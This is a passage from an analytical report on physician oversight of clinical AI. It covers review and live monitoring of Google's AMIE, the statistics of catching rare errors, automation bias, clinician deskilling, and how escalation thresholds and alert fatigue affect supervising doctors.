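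Twenty more experienced doctors, with a median of 12 years in practice, reviewed the results without knowing who had done the intake. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 doctors then rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the final decisions.

g-AMIE did the best intake. It covered 64 per cent of the warning signs on the examiners' lists, while the two human groups covered 40 and 52 per cent. Its leading diagnosis was correct in 82 per cent of scenarios, against 53 per cent for the early-career doctors and 63 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to an automated grader. Raters found no reply in which it definitely gave advice. The doubtful ones were mild, such as telling a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would help.

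The human groups were at a disadvantage, and the researchers warn against reading the results as a general comparison. Doctors rarely interview patients by text while withholding their suspected diagnosis, and these doctors had no training in doing so.

The reviewing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 scenarios (93.3 per cent). They accepted the same share of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80 per cent of those from the early-career doctors. The reviewing doctors' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four scenarios, left it unchanged in 43 and made it worse in 13 (21.7 per cent).

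Raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's scenarios, though this was better than the 40 and 28 per cent for the two human groups. In 43.3 per cent of g-AMIE's scenarios, they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately.

The reviewing doctors, however, thought they had a clinically significant reason to edit about 40 per cent of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups. Vedadi and colleagues suggest several explanations for the disagreement. The doctors had no training in this kind of review, and the screen gave them only two choices when some wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. Many edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and the raters may have valued what the reviewers cut. Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by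 a more ordinary one, could also have contributed, because g-AMIE's drafts started out better than the others and had more room to get worse.

### How many patients one doctor could approve

Doctors took about 60 per cent as long to review a g-AMIE case as to conduct a complete text consultation. The consultation time came from an earlier AMIE study, so the comparison is indirect. If the figure is right, a doctor could handle about 1.7 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.6) by reviewing cases instead of conducting consultations.

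At the Care Connect pace of 40 to 50 patients a day, that would mean 67 to 83 patients per doctor, or about two health centres. The example network of 20 centres and 800 patients would need ten to twelve doctors to approve every recommendation.

The 60 per cent also leaves out follow-up consultations. The doctors declined to send g-AMIE's message in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7 per cent). If each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the average patient would take up two-thirds of a consultation (0.6 + 0.067), and the gain would fall from 1.7 times to 1.5. In the example network, 6.7 per cent of patients is 53 a day. At ten minutes each, their follow-up consultations would take nearly nine hours, on top of the time spent reviewing cases. The real share of patients needing follow-up would probably be lower, because the researchers chose fairly difficult conditions and many people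 who come to a health centre have simpler problems such as sore throats and rashes.

Review in practice could also be faster because doctors would get used to the screen and developers could shorten the notes. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human groups', probably because its notes were wordier. Doctors asked for bullet points instead of long paragraphs.

Approval would probably also be slower in practice. A typed consultation takes longer than a spoken one, so a review that takes 60 per cent as long as a typed consultation may save little time compared with an ordinary visit. g-AMIE often left the objective part of the note empty, but in a real health centre the doctor would also have to check the nurse's measurements and perhaps an X-ray and old records. The doctor might also take longer knowing that a mistake could hurt somebody.

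Other small studies suggest that checking AI work properly takes time even when the work is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors checked AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own writing and found no safety-critical problems, but on average reported no time savings because they still had to verify everything. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI-written medical summaries with and without a tool that flagged omissions. A review took about 11 minutes either way. The clinicians were also marking omissions for the researchers, which probably slowed them down, but at that speed a doctor would review about 42 cases a day, roughly one health centre's daily caseload.

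In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts directly for others, and told the AI what to change for the rest. Instructing the AI took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, so a doctor supervising 20 centres would have to know the local practice at each one.

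Doctors can approve AI recommendations faster by checking them less carefully, so any claim that approval has become quicker should come with a count of the errors they missed.

### Watching every chat as it happens

AMIE has since talked with real patients under much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version did tell patients what might be wrong with them, as something to discuss with their doctor, so approval after the chat would have come too late.

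Instead, a doctor watched every chat from start to finish through a shared screen. Seven doctors took turns. They had to stop the chat if they saw a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the AI caused serious distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They never had to stop a chat.

Supervisors did step in with remarks, though, and Brodeur and colleagues report three. One ruled out a possible emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the last corrected AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. The study has now appeared in The Lancet, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google on 8 October 2026 in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Press accounts of the published version give higher numbers. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special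 chatbot shows a strong future* and TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* both report that supervisors caught one hallucination, a false statement by the AI, and added missing clinical information in five chats. Up to six of the 98 patients in the analysis therefore needed a correction or added information from the supervisor, even though no chat met the criteria for stopping.

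Zero stops in 100 chats is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If p is the true probability that a chat needs stopping, and the chats are independent, then:

chance of no stops in 100 chats = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If one chat in a hundred needed stopping, a study of this size would still have no stops 37 per cent of the time. At a rate of 3 per cent, it would have none just under 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians conventionally rule out values that would produce the observed result less than 5 per cent of the time, so the study rules out rates above about 3 per cent but not lower ones. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients when a study has no events, gives the same limit. In the example network, 3 per cent would be 24 patients a day. Showing that fewer than one chat in a thousand needs stopping would take about 3,000 chats in a row without a stop.

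Halfway through the study, the researchers also switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. Each version therefore handled only about 50 chats, and the upper limit for either one alone is about 6 per cent.

These limits apply only to patients like those in the study. It excluded pregnant women, patients with mental health complaints and people whom clinic staff had sent for emergency care. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so it could not show whether AMIE would recognise a real patient who did.

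Live monitoring on these terms saves doctors no time. Each chat took up one doctor, and the patient still saw another at the appointment. Vedadi and colleagues describe a looser arrangement for Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan Health. A general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each of Mo's replies and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues argue that the number of available doctors still limits this kind of service, which is why g-AMIE lets the doctor review the case later.

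A larger trial has begun, but no results appear to have come out by early October 2026. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced that Google would work with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare AI with standard practice in virtual care among patients across the country, subject to approval from an ethics board. In August, Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing. Google has published results from another national randomised study, Google Research's *SymptomAI*, but it compared experimental AI agents with one another, among 13,917 participants. As announced, the Included Health trial would not compare different amounts of supervision.

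### Does review add value?

If the doctor's edits usually leave g-AMIE's diagnoses the same or make them worse, a health service could reasonably question paying for them. Review takes up more than half of a consultation, and patients have to wait for it. The service could send g-AMIE's messages directly and use the doctors for patients who need a physical examination. The Boston study gives this argument some support. Raters who did not know which plan was whose found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

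The main reply is that doctors review recommendations to catch the rare one that could kill someone, and average quality is almost no guide to whether they do. Suppose one recommendation in a thousand contains such an error. A study with 60 scenarios then has a 94 per cent chance of including none, so it could find no benefit from review even if doctors caught every grave error they saw. The example network, with 800 patients a day, would produce about four such errors in a five-day week. If review prevented half of them, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

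That doesn't settle whether review is worth the doctors' time. At six minutes each (60 per cent of a ten-minute consultation), 800 reviews take 80 hours a day. If the AI makes one grave error per thousand patients and doctors catch half of them, they spend about 200 hours for each error caught. In that time they could give 1,200 patients a ten-minute consultation, and where doctors are scarce, some of those patients might otherwise get none. If one recommendation in a hundred were gravely wrong and doctors caught 90 per cent of these errors, they would spend about 11 hours per error caught, and few people would call the review pointless. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the AI makes grave errors and how many of them doctors catch, and the g-AMIE study was too small to measure either.

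The study does contain some encouraging examples. The doctor who told the woman with stomach pain when to go to hospital made the message safer in a way that a rating of diagnoses would not measure. g-AMIE's notes sometimes contained factual errors, and one omitted pain in the upper right abdomen and so described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The researchers looked at individual cases and found that the doctors consistently corrected such errors.

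But the reviewing doctor has only the information collected at intake. In the same stomach-pain scenario, the nurse practitioner or physician assistant asked about blood in the stool or vomit and learned that the woman had passed black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE did not mention them in the summary it read back to her. A doctor could check g-AMIE's note carefully against its transcript, find that they matched completely, and still not learn about the stools.

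Besides catching errors, approval gives a clear, though contested, answer to who is responsible for a mistake. It also produces a record of how often the AI's advice was acceptable, which a health service could use to decide when to check less. Utah has used approval as an opening stage in this way. The record is only as reliable as the doctors' checking, because any error they approve counts as a success.

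Researchers can measure how well doctors check AI drafts without waiting for rare disasters. They can plant dangerous errors in some drafts, mix these with sound drafts and count how many errors the doctors correct. With 100 planted errors, they could estimate the share doctors catch to within about ten percentage points. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, could make that share low.

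## Automation bias in doctors who review AI advice

Automation bias leads doctors into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice against the evidence. For example, the AI diagnoses bronchitis in a man with a three-week cough, and the doctor reads the record and approves the treatment even though the nurse has noted weight loss and night sweats, which suggest tuberculosis. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the AI fails to mention a shadow on the man's X-ray and the doctor doesn't look for one. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, applies the same two categories to clinicians.

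### Trust, anchoring and haste

A doctor who agrees with the AI is not necessarily biased. If a program reads chest X-rays more accurately than the doctor and nothing in the record contradicts its reading, the doctor is justified in trusting it, even if it turns out to be wrong. Refusing good advice can also lead to mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to solve, with or without the large language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not measure why doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, but they gained little from advice that was usually good.

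Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one receives, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a guess. Researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a doctor gives to advice is the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the advice that they close. If a doctor first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells on a slide are cancerous, the AI suggests 60 per cent and the doctor settles on 50, the weight is 0.5. A high weight is a mistake only if the advice is not good enough to justify it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the figure was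 about 54 per cent.

Haste can cause the same mistake without automation bias. A doctor who approves the bronchitis treatment after 36 seconds, without opening the nurse's notes, would probably have missed the weight loss even without an AI. To separate automation bias from other causes of error, an experiment needs cases in which the AI's advice is wrong and a way to tell what the doctors would have decided without it.

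### Flawed advice from a chatbot

The most relevant experiment took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

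Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9 per cent with sound advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, flawed advice lowered accuracy on the other three by about 29 points, to roughly 62 per cent.

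Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted it. They had 12.5 minutes per case, compared with the five minutes allowed for each escalated case in the example network.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the difference may come from doctors with flawed advice missing the help that the others received. Other experiments suggest that wrong advice is itself harmful. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than decisions made without AI. The trial also used written cases, as most randomised studies in this field do. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes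 a more realistic test, in which doctors heard suggestions while questioning a simulated patient, and the researchers again saw signs of over-reliance.

### Earlier experiments with images and hospital cases

The largest effect in this literature comes from mammography. According to Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

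| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced readers gave the wrong score more often than the right one. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that less experienced doctors also tend to gain the most from correct advice, so a health service cannot keep AI away from them without losing that benefit. It could hire only very experienced clinicians as supervisors, but a service short of doctors will have trouble finding them.

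The biggest of these trials, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), tested 457 clinicians on descriptions of hospital patients. Some saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, to 61.7 per cent. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, adding image-based explanations raised it only to 63.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

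Rosbach and colleagues came closest to isolating automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts' average error was smaller with the AI. But in 38 of the 560 estimates, about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier account of the same experiment, reports that the AI corrected 29 wrong answers. Average error can therefore fall even when AI advice leads experts to abandon more correct answers than it helps them fix wrong ones.

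Errors of omission have had less attention, although they matter just as much to a doctor who works from an AI's summary. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Its result still fits older research on computer-aided detection, cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found on their own.

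Automation bias may not be specific to machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same wrong advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. If so, a supervising clinician could be just as vulnerable to wrong advice from a confident nurse. Unlike a nurse, the AI advises on all 800 patients a day, in fluent prose and often with no second opinion on site.

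### What happens in real clinics

Evidence from ordinary practice is thinner and more mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, summarise a study of 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics where clinicians on site received advice from a language model. This is the setting closest to the health centres considered here. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8 per cent), and 67 of the 115 (58 per cent) appeared in the clinicians' final notes, although some clinicians might have made the same choice without the AI.

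In 118 other encounters, using the AI fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial of the Kenyan system, with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* shows that clinicians did not usually follow the model blindly, as they fully followed its advice in only 195 of 1,000 reviewed cases with serious warnings.

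An older example shows harm more directly. According to *Black Box Warning*, when computers misread heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show what the doctors did on the few occasions when the chatbot was wrong, because the comparison covered all their notes together.

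Doctors can do better overall with AI despite automation bias. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. However, a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea directly.

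Automation bias tends to grow as advice becomes harder to verify, and a remote supervisor has more trouble verifying advice than a doctor in the room. To check whether a coughing patient has lost weight, a doctor in the room can ask him or weigh him. A remote supervisor has to call the centre, and the patient may already have left. Experiments that give doctors all the evidence may therefore understate automation bias in remote supervision.

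### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half the cases. No health service would knowingly use an AI that was wrong so often. Researchers choose such rates because they want to study the effects of wrong advice, which good systems rarely give. If an AI were wrong once in 100 cases, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet the 12 errors that Dratsch's readers met in 40.

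The results therefore say little about how many errors would slip past a doctor in a real service each day. Nor do they give the share that the doctor would catch, and there are reasons to expect that share to be smaller when errors are rare. Some are perfectly rational. Suppose the doctor notices an odd detail that is 20 times as likely to appear when a recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Bayes' rule gives:

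odds that the recommendation is wrong = odds before noticing the detail × 20

If 30 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the detail raises the probability of an error to 90 per cent. If one in 100 is wrong, it raises the probability to only 17 per cent, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, to 2 per cent. A busy doctor who has learned that the AI is nearly always right will usually let the detail pass, and the recommendation will usually be sound, so justified trust is hard to tell from automation bias. A 2 per cent chance of error still justifies a phone call when the error could do serious harm, as with possible tuberculosis.

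People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that volunteers searching cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later found a similar pattern among radiologists. The radiologists missed about 30 per cent of the cancer cases added to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, but 12 per cent when half the cases they read were cancers.

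This establishes the effect in doctors who read images, but not in doctors who review AI advice. That would take a trial that varies how often the AI is wrong and counts the errors doctors catch at each rate, and no such trial of written recommendations appears to exist. The conditions for the effect are present, however. If one recommendation in 1,000 contained a grave error, a doctor working under prior approval and reviewing 67 to 83 cases a day, the pace that g-AMIE's results imply, would meet such an error about once every 12 to 15 working days.

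Vigilance, or sustained attention, is a separate problem because it declines with time on a task even if errors stay just as frequent. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. The closest evidence from doctors using AI comes from colonoscopy, where doctors responded less to repeated computer prompts as a sequence of procedures went on. They may have been tiring of the alerts more than losing attention, and they were watching camera images, not reading drafts. Nobody seems to have measured whether a supervising clinician catches fewer AI errors in the eighth hour than in the first.

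### The supervisor's own skill

The doctors in all these experiments learned medicine without AI and practised it for years. A supervising clinician who spends five years reviewing summaries may get worse at spotting errors.

The main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish endoscopy centres. Nineteen experienced endoscopists had begun to use AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

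Van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, with good reason. The researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, especially since doctors used the AI for only some patients in the later one. Three months is too short to show whether the loss lasts. The detection rate also depends on how many patients have adenomas, so a fall does not by itself prove that the doctors missed more of them. The study is a reasonable cause for concern, but it does not show how fast a health service's supervising clinician would lose skill.

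The endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies throughout, but a clinician who oversees 20 centres full-time stops questioning and examining patients altogether, so the clinician's skills could decline more. Younger doctors who start their careers by reviewing drafts might never build those skills.

As a precaution, each supervising clinician could see patients without AI for one day a week and have their unaided diagnoses tested regularly. Five doctors would then provide as much supervision as four do full-time. A single clinician would need someone else to cover all 20 centres on that day. One day a week is a guess, because no trial has shown how much practice without AI is enough.

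### Remedies and what they cost

Explaining the AI's reasoning did not remedy automation bias in the trial of 457 clinicians. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone. The format of the explanation may therefore matter. A doctor can check a written argument such as "no weight loss, so tuberculosis is unlikely" against the nurse's notes, but a coloured patch on an X-ray gives the doctor much less to check. General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites experiments in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

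A more specific warning has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. These ratings were based on the average judgement of three models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

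That result is encouraging, but planted errors are an easy test for the traffic light. The researchers altered one model's advice, so there was no reason to expect the models that rated it to make the same mistake. If all the models misjudge the same unusual illness, the light will be green, giving the doctor another reason to accept the wrong advice.

Asking doctors to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, known as cognitive forcing, also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since Rosbach's pathologists had all made an independent estimate two weeks earlier and still switched to wrong answers in 7 per cent of cases. It is also the slowest remedy. In Goh's trial, doctors without the model spent 9.4 minutes per case, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. Those were complex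 cases, and a sore throat would take less time. But if each of the 40 daily escalations in the example network took 9.4 minutes instead of five, the doctor would be busy for 78 per cent of the day instead of 42 per cent, and the average wait would rise from four minutes to 34.

In a lighter version, the doctor might read the nurse's record and write down one likely diagnosis before opening the AI's. If that adds a minute per case, the average wait rises only to six minutes. It is unknown whether this works as well as a full independent assessment.

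Withholding some recommendations keeps doctors in practice and stops the AI from misleading them in those cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite work by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which this approach reduced automation bias. Choosing which recommendations to withhold is difficult. A system can hold back advice when its confidence is low, but its confident errors will still reach the doctor. If the doctor works unaided on one case in five, and each of those takes 9.4 minutes, this adds an average of about 0.9 minutes per case.

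Planted errors take comparatively little of the doctor's time. The software could add one invented patient with a wrong recommendation to the doctor's list each day, and reveal it as a test once the doctor has responded. If this takes five minutes a day and the doctor reviews 40 cases, it adds about 0.1 minutes per case. After 100 working days, the service would have enough tests to reasonably estimate the share of planted errors the doctor catches. Planting also makes errors less rare, which might counter the low-prevalence effect, but researchers have so far used planted errors to measure doctors' vigilance, not to improve it. The software must prevent planted recommendations from reaching real patients.

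Training also takes little time per case. Twenty hours a year, spread over 40 cases a day for 220 days, comes to about 0.1 minutes each. Doctors in the Pakistani trial were still prone to automation bias after 20 hours of training, but because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

Tight time limits make automation bias worse. Half the estimates in the pathology experiment had a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts did not switch to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, they moved further towards the AI's number, on average 65% of the way instead of 58%. The opposite measure, a minimum time per case, seems untested. If review times average five minutes and vary as widely as the queue formula assumes, a three-minute minimum would add about 0.7 minutes per case, but doctors might not spend the extra time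 on the review.

The estimates below are for the 20-centre network with 40 escalated cases a day. They are calculated from the assumptions above, not from measurements of the remedies.

| Remedy | Evidence in clinicians | Extra minutes per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full judgement before seeing the AI's answer | Over-reliance falls but persists | about 4.4 |
| Withholding one recommendation in five | Some reduction in bias | about 0.9 |
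| Three-minute minimum | Untested; tight limits increased the size of errors | about 0.7 |
| One planted error a day | Measures the bias; effect on it unknown | about 0.1 |
| Twenty hours of training a year | Did not prevent the bias; benefit unmeasured | about 0.1 |
| Traffic light from other models | 7.6 points better with planted errors | about 0.1, if it takes five seconds to read |

The design of the screen may matter as much as any of these factors. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. They were labelling data and were not doctors, but a similar effect is plausible when doctors review AI advice. If approving the advice takes one click and rejecting it takes a typed justification and a phone call, the screen encourages approval.

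If a careful service combined the one-minute first diagnosis, the three-minute minimum and the daily planted error, each case would take about 6.8 minutes. With 5 per cent of patients escalated, the doctor would be busy for about 57 per cent of the day and the average wait would be about nine minutes. With 10 per cent escalated, the doctor would have about 540 minutes of work in a 480-minute day.

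## Escalation and alert fatigue

Review by exception spares the doctor most of the reading, but the person or system that chooses the cases then makes the most important decision. In the example network, the supervising clinician might see the records of only 40 or 80 of the day's 800 patients, and cannot help the others.

### Who decides that a case needs the doctor

The simplest choice is a fixed rule, such as escalating every child whose blood oxygen is below 92 per cent, whatever the AI concludes. Staff can read such a rule, test it and predict what it will do. But it covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and it can go off at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a faulty hospital reminder to check a new inpatient's home medicines, which also went off when an outpatient clinician opened the record.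 Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had more success with rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that reminders built into Penda's records, along with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from the national level of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. But the reminders covered only some common conditions, and many diagnostic errors remained.

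The AI could instead escalate the cases it is unsure about, but this works only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers gave the chatbots 112 written psychiatric cases and asked for an urgency level and a confidence rating. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings collected, 95.6 per cent were "high", including those for all 23 answers that placed an emergency in a less urgent category. Escalating only the cases rated below "high" would have caught none of those errors.

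A second AI could check the first. Suppose 1 per cent of the 800 patients are seriously ill, and both systems have 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity and make their mistakes independently. If either system can escalate a case, together they miss only 1 per cent of the seriously ill, but they raise false alarms for 19 per cent of the other patients. The doctor then gets about 158 alerts a day, or 13 hours of work at five minutes each. If both must agree, the doctor gets only about 14 alerts a day, but the systems miss 19 per cent of the seriously ill. Real models learn from similar text and probably share some mistakes, so a second one would catch fewer of the first one's misses than in this calculation.

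A local nurse is in the room with the patient and may notice that a child is limp before any software does. But a nurse who relies on the AI is also vulnerable to automation bias, and the AI has only the information the nurse types in. In three of 12 safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, the software could not have helped, because staff had not entered the relevant detail or the patient had left too early.

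Finally, patients can ask for a doctor themselves, but some won't, and others will play down their symptoms, which can also mislead the AI. In a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high when symptoms were played down, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

A careful service would let any of these routes reach the doctor, accepting that each adds false alarms of its own.

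### Moving the threshold

An AI that sorts patients can give each one a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which a case goes to the doctor. The AI in the queue example, with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity, sends the doctor about 86 alerts a day, of which about seven are correct. It sends no alert for about one of the network's eight seriously ill patients each day (0.8 on average).

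A lower cut-off catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The size of both increases depends on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of ill patients and of everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that one cut-off gives exactly the 90 per cent figures.

| Ill patients flagged | Others flagged | Alerts a day | Alerts that are correct | Ill patients missed in a five-day week | Doctor's work a day |
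| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 2% | 22 | 25% | 12 | 110 min |
| 80% | 4% | 40 | 16% | 8 | 200 min |
| 90% | 10% | 86 | 8% | 4 | 430 min |
| 95% | 18% | 150 | 5% | 2 | 750 min |
| 99% | 41% | 330 | 2% | 0.4 | 1,650 min |

At forty alerts a day, a new case waits only about four minutes for the doctor, but this AI catches only 80 per cent of seriously ill patients and misses eight a week. Catching 90 per cent would find four more of them a week, and each one would require about 58 extra alerts, or nearly five hours of the doctor's time. Going from 90 to 95 per cent takes about 13 hours per extra patient, and going from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 47.

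It may be worth five hours of a doctor's time to find one case of meningitis, but not to find one sprained wrist that needs a splint. A service can therefore set a low escalation threshold for a few deadly conditions and a higher one for the rest.

### What happens when most alerts are wrong

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings when many of them are false or unimportant. Most of the evidence on it comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions but lets them override the warning. A 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates for drug-interaction alerts of 49 to 96 per cent in different health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alerts can make overriding a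 habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the few alerts that matter.

A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue, since a doctor may override a drug alert because they already know the patient tolerates the drug. For this reason, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers against relying on override rates alone. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study from 2026, describes alert fatigue as poorly understood and inconsistently measured.

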